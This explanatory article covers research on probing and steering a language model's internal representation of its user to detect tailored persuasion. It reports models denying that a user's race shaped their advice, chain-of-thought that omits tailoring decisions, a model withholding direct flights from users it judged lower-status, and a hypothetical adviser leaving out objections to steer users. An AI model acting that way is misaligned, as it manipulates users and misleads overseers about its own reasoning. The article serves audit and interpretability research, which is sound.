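# Reading a language model's internal representation of its user to detect tailored influence

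## What is a model's representation of its user, and why inspect it?

A good reply from a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude usually depends on who is asking. A law student and a recent widow who ask about inheritance tax need different answers. Models that learn to predict and answer human writing therefore pick up clues about the writer, such as age, schooling, income, politics and mood. A language model's *user model* is its internal representation of what it has inferred about the person it is talking to. ("Model" on its own means the language model.) Researchers can read parts of the user model, and one reason to try is that people now ask these systems moral and political questions, where they can't check the advice against a known answer.

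Suppose Ana, who is anxious and deferential, and Ben, who is confident and sceptical, each ask an AI adviser how much weight the interests of future generations should carry against those of people alive now. Ana starts with "Sorry if this is a silly question" and asks what the experts think. Ben says he hasn't yet heard a good case for worrying about people who don't exist.

Suppose the adviser's replies push both Ana and Ben towards giving future people nearly full weight. The adviser tells Ana that many respected philosophers think a person's date of birth has no bearing on how much their suffering matters, and that she need not work all this out alone. It tells Ben that if he discounts wellbeing at 3 per cent a year, one life today outweighs nineteen lives a century from now, and asks whether he would defend that. Ana and Ben don't see each other's replies. Both replies are fluent and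 everything in them is true, but they leave out that people may owe more to those they share a life with, and that hardly anyone can predict what a sacrifice made today will do in a hundred years.

To pick arguments this way, an adviser needs some picture of its listener. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 study, gives the example of a con artist, who has to know what a particular victim will believe because one unbelievable claim can end a long con. If a language model's arguments depend on such a picture, the picture must be somewhere in the model's computation, and someone might be able to find it there.

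### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a running sum. Each token has its own running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in:

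new stream = old stream + what the layer computed

Within a layer, one component (attention) copies information from one token's stream to another's, and a second component works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. The numbers a model computes along the way are its *activations*.

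The stream can hold more than the words of Ana's message. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and attention can carry it to later tokens. So when the model begins its reply, the stream at the last token may hold something that amounts to "this writer is unsure of herself", even though Ana never says so.

### What it takes to represent an attribute

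"May hold something" is vague, and philosophers have tried to tighten it. The weakest requirement is that the activations carry information about the attribute. In the usual mathematical sense, a state R carries information about an attribute Z if knowing R reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) > 0

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | R) is what remains once R is known. Carrying information about Z is a very weak requirement, since nearly everything correlates with something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, therefore adds three conditions: the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the attribute, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. His example is a map of Toronto. The map carries the same information about the streets whether someone navigates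 by it or can only soak up spilled milk with it, but only the navigator is using what it represents.

The philosopher Harding, whose account Yetman discusses, adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Yetman leaves that out of his own conditions, but a user model can be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents six frontier models misjudging an author's age on passages whose style runs against the stereotype for that age. An adviser that wrongly takes Ben for a nervous teenager may still choose its arguments for one, so anyone checking for tailoring needs to know what the model inferred, even if the inference is wrong.

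The standard tool for checking whether activations carry information about an attribute is a *probe*, which is a small classifier. Researchers collect conversations in which they know the user's attribute, record the activations at some layer, and train the classifier to predict the attribute from those numbers alone. If it predicts well on new conversations, the usual conclusion, in the formulation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that the model has learned information relevant to the property. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into a probability:

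p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w and b are what the probe learned, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The output, say "older adult, 80%", is a *reading*. A more recent alternative is a *decoder*, a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations in plain words.

A reading shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed on a simple synthetic task that models can incidentally encode a property they don't need for the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

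Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations, which is called *steering*. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews one common method, in which researchers record activations on contrasting sets of inputs and use them to compute a direction that represents the concept. They then add that direction to the residual stream while the model writes and check whether the reply changes. In Ana's case, they would shift the stream from "deferential" towards "confident" and check whether the reply uses arithmetic instead of appealing to experts.

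### Where the information comes from

Ana has told the model some things about herself directly, as users often do. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million messages.

Other information comes from the operator (the company or researcher running the service) or from a memory file that persists between conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 users. They detected no request from the user to remember anything in 96 per cent of cases. About 28 per cent of entries held personal data as European law defines it, and 52 per cent held psychological information (a desire, intention, emotion or belief). One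 entry records the user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. An adviser with such an entry about Ana in its context would not need to infer her anxiety from her apologies.

The remainder the model infers from what a person writes about and how. The distinction matters for inspection because stated and supplied facts exist as text. An auditor with access to the whole context, memory and hidden instructions included, can simply read them, and a probe that finds them in the activations has found nothing new. An inference leaves no such record unless the system happens to write it down. (The sources do mix. Most of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues studied were directly grounded in what the user had written, but a system can equally save a guess and later treat it as a fact.)

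### How much ordinary writing gives away

Language models' ability to infer personal facts from text surprised people in 2024, including researchers. *Language Models Model Us* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 read about 300 words from each of several hundred old dating profiles and guessed facts about the writers. It got gender right 86 per cent of the time, ethnicity 82 per cent and college education 79 per cent, compared with the 50 to 60 per cent expected from guessing by population frequencies. Its probability estimates for age and sexual orientation were no better than those frequencies.

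In a recent study of real conversations, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages they had flagged for explicit demographic self-identification and had a language model guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 1 when every guess is right. The scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the signal for gender and country was present in the first 5 per cent of a person's history. The gender result is more informative than the country result, because the four candidate countries lie on three continents and are easy to tell apart.

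Politics is closer to Ana and Ben's conversation. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a small Llama model guess whether forum users were Republicans or Democrats. Random guessing scores 0.5 on their measure. GPT-4o scored 0.69 for Debate.org users and 0.80 for Reddit users when it used only posts outside the politics category and relied on the texts about which it reported most confidence. The Reddit score probably overstates GPT-4o's ability, because the researchers picked people whom partisan communities consistently upvoted. Guesses from single texts scored only 0.53 to 0.65 across both models and sites. A model might therefore learn little about Ben's politics from one message but a good deal from a year of chats.

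Anxiety and deference are personality traits, and the evidence that models can infer personality is more mixed. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, found that commercial chatbots could score the five standard personality traits from video diaries and spoken streams of thought, agreeing with people's own questionnaires about as well as established methods do. Everyday chat logs contain less evidence of personality. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small text classifiers on the real ChatGPT logs of 668 people and beat chance for some traits and some kinds of conversation. The largest gain they highlight, 44 per cent over baseline for extraversion, came from chats about relationships and personal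 reflection. Those classifiers are far weaker than a current chat model, so their scores don't show how much a current model could infer. The gain from personal conversations is still suggestive, because those are the conversations in which people ask for moral advice.

### Why one reply, or a direct question, settles little

Ana can't reliably tell whether her answer was tailored by rereading it, because tailoring is a difference between replies to different users. Her reply would read the same if the adviser gave everybody the appeal to expert opinion. She would need to know whether it would have answered a user like Ben differently, and she can't see his reply. Skilful tailoring also leaves few obvious signs. In the experiment behind *Tailored to you* (2026), the hidden instructions gave the chatbot details about the user and told it to show personalisation through content, tone and suggestions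 rather than by announcing what it knew.

Someone with more access can run a *user-swap test*, which keeps the question fixed, changes only who seems to be asking, and compares the arguments. The test needs many replies because a model's word choice is partly random, so even two answers to the same person will differ. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) showed that hints of a user's race shifted models' recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods, using 8,600 queries per model for each of the two tasks. Such a test can establish that the arguments differ, but it gives less evidence about which inference made them differ, and it covers only the swaps that somebody thought to try.

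Asking the model may not tell Ana whether it tailored its answer to her. Kantharuban and colleagues followed up by asking models, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had suggested averaged 17.1 per cent Black residents, against 12.5 per cent for users who had given no hint of race. Every model in the study showed the same kind of gap for non-White users. When race had come up only implicitly, the models acknowledged its influence at most 7.7 per cent of the time. These are all old models, but part of the problem does not depend on a model's age. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates an explanation of its answer by the same process that generated the answer, without access to any record of how it produced that answer.

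Asking the model is still somewhat useful. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tracked a model through training and found that the faithfulness of its self-reports rose to 0.83 without explicit training for self-report. But Ana may not be able to tell from a report's wording whether it is accurate, correct by luck, or a rationalisation.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a better place to check. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, with cues about the user that included sceptical versus deferential and utilitarian versus duty-based ethics. Some cues stated the preference in a summary. Others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers then counted how often an answer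 followed the user's leaning while the written reasoning recorded no decision to tailor:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records that decision in 40 per cent of them, then 30 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue with no record of it. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the user's preference. Some of the unrecorded cases may be coincidence, since each topic had only two sides and an answer could match the user's side by chance. Even so, the written reasoning is least informative when nobody has stated the trait and the model has had to infer it, which is when Ana most needs it.

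### The chain that detection needs

Reading the activations offers a way round the adviser's own account of itself. To catch tailored influence by that route, an auditor has to establish four things:

1. The model infers an attribute of the user, such as Ana's deference.
2. A probe or decoder can read that inference from the activations.
3. The inference changes which arguments the user gets, or how the reply frames them.
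4. The change is of an objectionable kind.

An auditor who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four links, given those before it, is only about 41 per cent sure of the whole chain, because the probabilities multiply.

A probe may appear to read the user model when it is only picking up wording. Yida Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 built a dashboard that shows users such readings, reported accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier using the words alone does almost as well. Separately, a correct reading may be of something that doesn't affect the answer. There is some encouraging evidence on this from recommendations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger changes in activations go with larger changes in what the model recommends. But what holds for recommending a neighbourhood may not hold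 for arguing about future generations.

The last link, from tailoring to manipulation, requires a judgment about the reply itself. Hardly anyone would object if the adviser used shorter sentences for Ana because she seems tired, but many people would if it left out the best objection because she seems unlikely to ask for one. Philosophers disagree about where between those cases manipulation begins. Even if a probe is right about Ana and steering shows that the representation affects the reply, the auditor still has to read the arguments and judge them.

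## Can simple probes find a user's age, gender and status inside a chat model?

Most work on reading user models with probes builds on one experiment. Yida Chen and colleagues, the Harvard group that built the 2024 dashboard, studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and record its activations. Outsiders can't do that with ChatGPT or Claude, so nearly all the evidence on probes comes from smaller open models. The group trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, then used them to change the model's replies. Later researchers have reused the group's methods and conversations, and a weakness in the conversations affects some of this later work.

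### Conversations with invented users

Few real chats come with reliable facts about the user, so the Harvard group had language models write the training conversations. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself played specific kinds of users, such as adolescents, older adults, women, or people of lower status. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute.

The label on each conversation records what the writing model was told to portray, so it describes a fictional user. A model told to sound like an older adult will probably mention grandchildren or retirement, whether or not older people do so when they ask a chatbot for help. The group had to drop a third gender category for a related reason. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the generated conversations and the classifiers trained on them mixed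 up non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

### How the probe reads an attribute

To read a user's age, the researchers added an unfinished sentence to the end of a conversation, in the chatbot's voice: "I think the age of this user is". They ran the text through Llama-2-Chat and recorded the residual stream at the last token, "is". Predicting the next word requires whatever information the model has inferred about the user's age, so that information should be easy to find there. For the other attributes, they replaced "age" with "gender", "education" and so on.

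The probe is the logistic formula from the previous section, with the constant b left out:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here x is the residual-stream vector, θ holds the learned weights, and ⟨x, θ⟩ is the weighted sum. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, x and θ have 5,120 entries each. With three entries the whole calculation fits on two lines. Suppose that x = (2, 1, 1) and that the probe for "older adult" has θ = (1, −1, 0.5). Then

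⟨x, θ⟩ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

The reading is "older adult, 82%". Each age group has its own θ, and the group with the highest score is the probe's answer.

On conversations they were not trained on, the probes were right 98 per cent of the time for age, 97 per cent for socioeconomic status, 96 per cent for education and 94 per cent for gender. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for age, which had four categories, 33 per cent for education and status, which had three each, and 50 per cent for gender.

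These probes depend on a sentence that the user didn't type, such as "I think the age of this user is". The model might not estimate Ana's age until it has to finish that sentence, so the probes show what it can infer from the conversation, which may be more than it uses when it answers her.

The probes that rely on the added sentence are called *reading probes*. The Harvard group also trained *control probes* without it, using the activations at the end of the user's latest message, where the model is about to begin its reply. Control probes are a little less accurate, at 0.96 for age, 0.95 for status, 0.93 for education and 0.91 for gender. An auditor who wants to know what an adviser had inferred about Ana as it started to answer her should still prefer the control probe, because it uses the activations from that moment.

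### Using the probe to change the reply

The weights θ can also serve as a steering direction. To make the model treat a user as older, the researchers multiplied the "older adult" weights by a chosen strength and added the result to the residual stream at several layers while the model wrote its reply.

In the three-number example, adding θ once raises the score by 1² + (−1)² + 0.5² = 2.25, and subtracting it lowers the score by the same amount. One subtraction takes the score from 1.5 to −0.75 and the reading from 82 to 32 per cent. A second subtraction lowers the reading to 5 per cent. The reading has to change because θ contains the weights used to compute it. The experiment tests whether the reply changes as well.

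The researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute, 120 in all, whose answers might depend on that attribute. For each question, they generated one reply while steering the model towards one kind of user and another while steering it towards a contrasting kind, such as upper and lower status. They asked GPT-4 to match each reply to the kind of user. It matched the large majority of pairs correctly, while guessing would get about half right. Steering worked better with the control probes' directions than with the reading probes', even though control probes are worse at reading the attributes.

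The test is lenient because it compares replies pushed towards opposite ends of an attribute, so it can succeed even if an ordinary conversation never takes the model near either end. But some of the changes affected content as well as tone. In one conversation about travel, the model offered direct flights when the user's inferred status was higher, but said none existed when that status was lowered. In the follow-up, the prices of the items the model suggested rose step by step as the researchers increased the user's inferred status.

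The experiment's flight example is the closest to what might happen to Ana. A traveller who is told that there are no direct flights has no reason to suspect that the answer depended on a guess about their income, although the traveller, unlike Ana, could look the flights up.

### Which details of a message move the reading

*What gives you away*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports a small study of which words lead a probe to classify a user as, for example, "lower status". The results are tentative because they come from one person's experiments on one 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The author took 48 neutral messages on topics such as cooking, travel and work, and changed one feature at a time to produce 520 pairs. The author then ran probes built with the Harvard method on both versions in each pair.

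Emoji had the largest effect on the gender reading. Adding one shifted the score (before σ is applied) by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. The emoji changed the answer in 15 per cent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. A price word such as "cheapest" or "five-star" changed the status category in 27 per cent of pairs. Luxury words changed it in 6 of 10 pairs, and budget words in 1 of 16. More complex grammar shifted the education reading slightly more than stating one's education did. Switching between British and American spelling had almost no effect.

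The author retrained the probes on three other open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the cues ranked in much the same order, though the sizes of their effects differed.

The study also shows that a probe's percentage can mislead. On a neutral message, the gender probe gives "male, 94%", a score of about +2.75. Adding "As a dad of three" raises the score by 2.75 to 5.5, or 99.6%, while adding "As a mum of three" lowers it by 2.75 to zero, or 50%. The two phrases are equally strong evidence to the probe, but the mother still gets 50% because the starting score leans so far towards male. A dashboard that displayed "male, 94%" beside a question about pasta would be showing that starting score rather than evidence about the user's gender.

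It is unclear whether that lean comes from the model or the probe. In the comments, a reader suggested that the probe might be at fault. The author replied that the model answers "male" 78 per cent of the time when asked directly after one neutral message, while the probe predicts "male" 85 per cent of the time in a further test. These figures suggest that both contribute to the lean.

Strangely, the probes score "My husband and I" as more male than "My wife and I". In further tests, mentioning a brother or sister also shifted the score towards that person's gender. The probes seem to pick up the gender of people mentioned in the conversation as well as the user's. Similarly, the post's mood probe only partly separates the user's emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation.

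### When someone else takes over the keyboard

A user model should change when the user does. Another small LessWrong study tested this on the same size of Llama model, with age probes trained on the Harvard conversations. Each test conversation had five user messages, the first two from one age group and the rest from another. In one, a child asks about the biggest dinosaur and then writes that his mother is taking over. In another, the messages switch without warning from questions about a teddy bear to a request for an office memo.

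When the messages announced the change, the probe switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, it took up to two more exchanges on average, though it detected new adolescent users at once. The study used only 48 conversations for each version, and a language model wrote all of them.

The quick switch could mean that the model is keeping track of its user. But a program that only counts words would probably switch as quickly, since a memo about project deadlines and a message about a teddy bear have few words in common. The same study did find a gap between the probe and the model's own answers. When asked for the user's age group, the model mostly answered "child", regardless of who had been writing.

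### Stereotypes and stated identity

The invented users in the Harvard conversations reveal themselves largely through stereotypes, so these conversations can't show what a probe has picked up. A "woman" may state her gender outright, mention a stereotyped hobby, or do both. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) make this criticism in *Reading Between the Prompts* and separate explicit statements from stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, so that they controlled exactly what each user disclosed and which stereotypes came up, and ran them through three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

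The probes were trained only on opening lines, some of which revealed a detail about the user, such as an age of 16, and some of which revealed nothing. Their possible outputs included "no information". The user then asked for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some with stereotyped associations and some without.

Stereotyped topics changed the probes' readings even when users had said nothing about themselves. After conversations that mentioned items such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma read the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral conversations. On Llama the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. But when the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. The assumption showed more clearly when the user asked for a story. When asked to write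 about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also had users state one identity and then talk about things stereotypically linked to another. Stating an identity usually weakened the effect of the stereotypes but didn't remove it. On Llama, the probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. On Gemma, stereotypes still had an effect for most groups, and the model's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often.

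So if Ana told the adviser that she was confident and wanted the strongest objections, her apologies might still lead the model to represent her as less confident. These studies didn't test confidence, which may behave differently from gender, but an auditor could not assume that what the model has inferred about a user matches what the user says.

These probes' readings also drift. In long neutral conversations, where the right answer was "no information", the probes on Llama and Gemma tended towards "child". By the sixth round, a probe trained on opening lines is working with text unlike its training data, and some of its errors there may be noise. The comparisons above are between stereotyped and neutral conversations of the same length, which removes much of that drift.

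### How much the words give away by themselves

In October 2026 Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, tried to predict users' attributes from the Harvard conversations without using a language model. The resulting paper, *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's accuracy means little until we know how accurate a much simpler method could have been.

The *text-only floor* is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from the words of the conversation alone. Garg's classifier counts single words, pairs of words and short runs of letters, and learns which counts go with which label. It has no knowledge of what any word means. Above the floor lies the *ceiling*, the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input, and the distance between them is the *headroom*:

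headroom = ceiling − floor

share of headroom recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Only probe accuracy above the floor can show that the model has done something word counts can't. The table compares the published accuracies with Garg's floors. Its last column gives the floor for a classifier trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations by Llama-2-Chat.

| Attribute | Guessing | Reading probe | Control probe | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Floor across writers |
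|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.90 |

Every reading probe falls within the interval around the floor, and every control probe falls below the floor. On gender, where the reading probe does best relative to the floor, it recovers about a quarter of the headroom between the floor and a perfect score, calculated from rounded figures as (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. For education the share is negative. Garg warns against relying on these shares because the headroom is so small. The test set is a fifth of the data, about 580 to 900 conversations, so one percentage point is about six to nine conversations.

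The words that reveal these traits are in the users' messages. A classifier that saw only those messages did as well as one that also saw the chatbot's replies. It partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes such characters, so accuracy drops in the last column, where the writer changes.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. They don't show that it lacks one either. If a role-played grandmother mentions her grandchildren, the model would carry the word "grandchildren" in its activations whether or not it had a user model, and a probe could score 0.98 in either case.

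No probe can beat a perfect reader of the text, because everything a model infers about Ana from her messages was already in them. The useful comparison is with a crude text classifier, on conversations where that classifier fails. The Harvard data may contain some. A classifier trained and tested only on the gender conversations that Llama-2-Chat wrote reached just 0.77, which leaves room for a probe to do better. A probe score for that subset would be more informative than the pooled 0.94.

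A probe can pass Garg's test when its training and test material share no useful words. Garg applied the method to work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on whether models represent the truth of a statement. Their probes, trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, distinguished true from false Spanish translations with an accuracy of 0.97, while word counts gave an accuracy of 0.49, about chance.

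### Probes that carry over to new cues

*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes an experiment on user attributes that comes close to that design. The researchers trained probes on messages in which users state their gender, race and class, then tested them on messages that mention only a name, a job or a taste. They used four models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, all newer than Llama-2.

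The training messages also mention other people, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that only reacts to the word "rich" would get such messages wrong, so it has to learn to distinguish the speaker's wealth from the neighbor's. The researchers also tested the probes on harder cases, such as a pregnant speaker who describes a man giving up his seat for her, and report that accuracy stayed high. The forum study's probes, which had no such training, made mistakes when users mentioned husbands or sisters.

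When users mentioned only their jobs, the gender readings closely followed the real share of women in each job. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.87 for the three larger models, where 1 would mean that the probe put all the jobs in the right order. Class readings followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. On one of the models, Magistral, the probe would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one typically male and one typically female first name 98.9 per cent of the time.

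A word counter trained on "I'm a woman" learns almost nothing about the word "nanny", so it would have little basis for separating nannies from plumbers. The association between occupation and gender comes from the model, which encodes it along the same direction as a stated gender. This is much better evidence that models connect indirect cues with a user's likely attributes than the Harvard accuracies are. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report how well a text-only classifier does, and letter patterns could help a word counter with names (many female names end in "a").

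More seriously, the job readings may not be about the user at all. "Nanny" has female associations, and the activations may carry them whoever the nanny is. The job messages were all in the first person, so they don't show whether "my neighbour is a nanny" would move the reading just as far. The checks with pregnant speakers and rich neighbours make that less likely, but they didn't test it for jobs.

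Neplenbroek and colleagues set up clashes between a user's stated gender and their hobbies. They had trained their probes only on opening lines, so a word counter trained the same way would keep reporting the stated gender and ignore the hobbies. The probes' readings instead shifted towards the gender the hobbies suggested, which means that the error came from something in the model's activations. Such readings are particularly useful to an auditor looking for tailoring, because they show the model's mistaken picture of a user where the text alone would give the right one.

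Chen and colleagues also report that probes trained on the role-played conversations identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5 per cent accuracy, with no further training. This is evidence that the probes learned more than how GPT-3.5 writes characters, but it is hard to say how strong the evidence is without knowing how well a classifier that only counts words would do on the same comments. Probes trained on planted cues have also failed on more natural conversations, so success on the Reddit comments doesn't guarantee success on other data.

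### What steering adds

The Harvard group's steering experiment is its best answer to Garg, although the experiment came two years earlier. A word counter can predict that a user is poor, but nobody can add its weights to a residual stream and make a model withhold direct flights. When adding the probe's direction changes the content of replies, the probe has found something that affects the model's later computation. Garg agrees that accuracy and causal use are separate questions, and measures only accuracy.

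However, steering only shows that the model responds when someone pushes it along the direction. It doesn't show whether an ordinary conversation ever pushes it that way. The direction might also represent something broader than a belief about the user. For example, pushing towards "child" could trigger a simple, cheerful writing style that suits a child, even if the model has no representation of who is reading.

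The strength of the steering also matters. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the Harvard steering method to restore the identity that a user had stated, and it worked well. At the end of the conversation, the model gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77 per cent of cases. As they increased the strength, the replies mentioned the group more and more, until the steering was just forcing the model to output the group's name and nothing else. They also tried steering towards "no information" to stop the model from making assumptions about users who had disclosed nothing, but its replies to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This suggests that the probe's "no information" direction doesn't capture what the model does when it has no view of its user.

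Two findings make the style explanation less plausible. The follow-up to the Harvard study reports that steering affected replies in the same way as stating the user's attributes in the conversation, which would be expected if the direction carried the same information as the statement. A change of style alone also seems unlikely to make a model deny that direct flights exist.

A more direct test would cancel an inference that the model has made by itself. *What gives you away* reports a single trial of this. A user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the gender probe reads "male, 88%". With one emoji added, it reads "female, 90%", and the reply contains more about anxiety and more reassurance. Steering the activations back towards male, with the emoji still in the message, removed the extra reassurance.

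This is the right kind of test, and it is similar to what an auditor would want to do with Ana's apologies. But it is only one example, and an unusual one. Going from 88 per cent male to 90 per cent female shifts the probe's score by about 4.2, nearly seven times as much as an emoji did on average. Later studies have tested causation on a larger scale.

The steering results and the probes' success on new cues make it likely that these models represent their users' gender, and probably class and race, in a form that simple probes can read. The evidence for age and education depends more on the role-played conversations. None of this evidence supports treating 0.98 as the chance that a reading is right about a real person, because that figure comes from characters written to be recognisable. Nobody in these studies built a probe for deference or scepticism, the traits on which Ana and Ben differ.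 The closest is the forum study's mood probe, which might well label Ana as anxious if she asked for help with an anxious friend.

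## How can a reader recover what the model itself believes about the user?

Most of the probes in the previous section learned from labels that recorded who the user was, or whom a role-playing model had been told to portray. An auditor looking for tailored influence needs labels for the model's own belief about the user, true or false. If the adviser has mistaken Ben for a nervous teenager, a probe that correctly reports "confident adult" hides the problem. ("Belief" here means an assumption that shapes the model's answers, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

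Nobody has a set of correct labels for what a model believes about its user. Users can describe themselves in a survey, but their answers don't show what a model such as Llama has concluded about them. Two research groups, one at Transluce (a non-profit AI research lab) and one in Munich, have instead taken the labels from the model's own answers.

### Questions whose answers presuppose something

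*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *revealed belief*, the user attribute that a model's answers presuppose. In the paper's example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. A model that gives the rate for the euro has assumed that the user is French. If the model also answers "Paris" when the user asks about "the capital", the assumption is consistent across questions. If a user who mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing gets answers about Japan, the assumption depends on the conversation.

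To measure a revealed belief, the Transluce researchers add a follow-up question to the conversation, one that the model can hardly answer without assuming something about the user. They collect several answers and have another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge which value of the attribute each answer assumed. Then they average:

p(value) = mean, over the answers, of the judge's probability that the answer assumed that value

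A follow-up question might be "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" If one answer recommends a dress, the judge might assign a probability of 0.9 to "female". If another answer mentions both dresses and suits, the judge might assign 0.5. The revealed belief is the average of the two, a 0.7 probability that the user is female.

The same approach could work for deference, although Choi and colleagues don't report trying it. An auditor could copy Ana's conversation and ask the model to write several versions of a scene in which her doctor recommends an operation, then do the same with Ben's. If Ana agrees at once in most versions and Ben asks for the evidence in most of his, the model has different beliefs about how deferential they are.

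But follow-up questions can bias the result. When the researchers asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the earlier conversation. A follow-up also forces the model to choose an answer. The model may have had no belief about Ana's gender while it was discussing future generations, and formed one only when it had to write about her. The unfinished sentence in the Harvard group's reading probes raises the same doubt. A reader that uses the activations from the original conversation avoids the extra question, but it still needs revealed beliefs as training labels.

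### Training one model to read another

Transluce's reader is a decoder. The method comes from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which made the decoder from a copy of the model under study. In one test, the decoder had to identify hidden instructions given to the original model. It received only the activations from the user's message, yet it was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which received both the message and the reply. The activations therefore contained information about the instructions that was not obvious from the text.

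Choi and colleagues built a training set specifically for user attributes. It covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often someone exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every example pairs a hidden instruction that reveals a value with a question whose answer should depend on it. In one example, the hidden instruction is "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month," and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

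A model may ignore such a hint, so the researchers checked its revealed belief and kept an example only if it met two conditions:

1. The value in the hidden instruction was the one with the highest probability.
2. Its probability was at least slightly higher than without the instruction: p(value) > p(value without instruction) + 0.01.

The second condition deals with the model's default assumptions, such as that users are American. About one in five examples survived for Llama-3.1-8B (78,964 of 399,232), and about one in four for the 70-billion-parameter version. The filter is still fairly loose, because a margin of 0.01 is small when the estimate comes from only two answers. The hint probably made no difference in some of the surviving examples. A later check by stronger models removed some more examples.

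The researchers then recorded Llama's activations at the tokens of the user's question and discarded those at the hidden instruction, so that the decoder could not read the sentence about exercise directly. It received only what attention had carried from that sentence into the question about calories.

The decoder's own input is a row of question marks, one for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's exercise frequency is?" As the decoder processes the question marks, the researchers overwrite its residual stream with the recorded activations, a step called *patching*. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the correct answer more probable, which means minimising

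loss = −log p(answer | question, patched activations)

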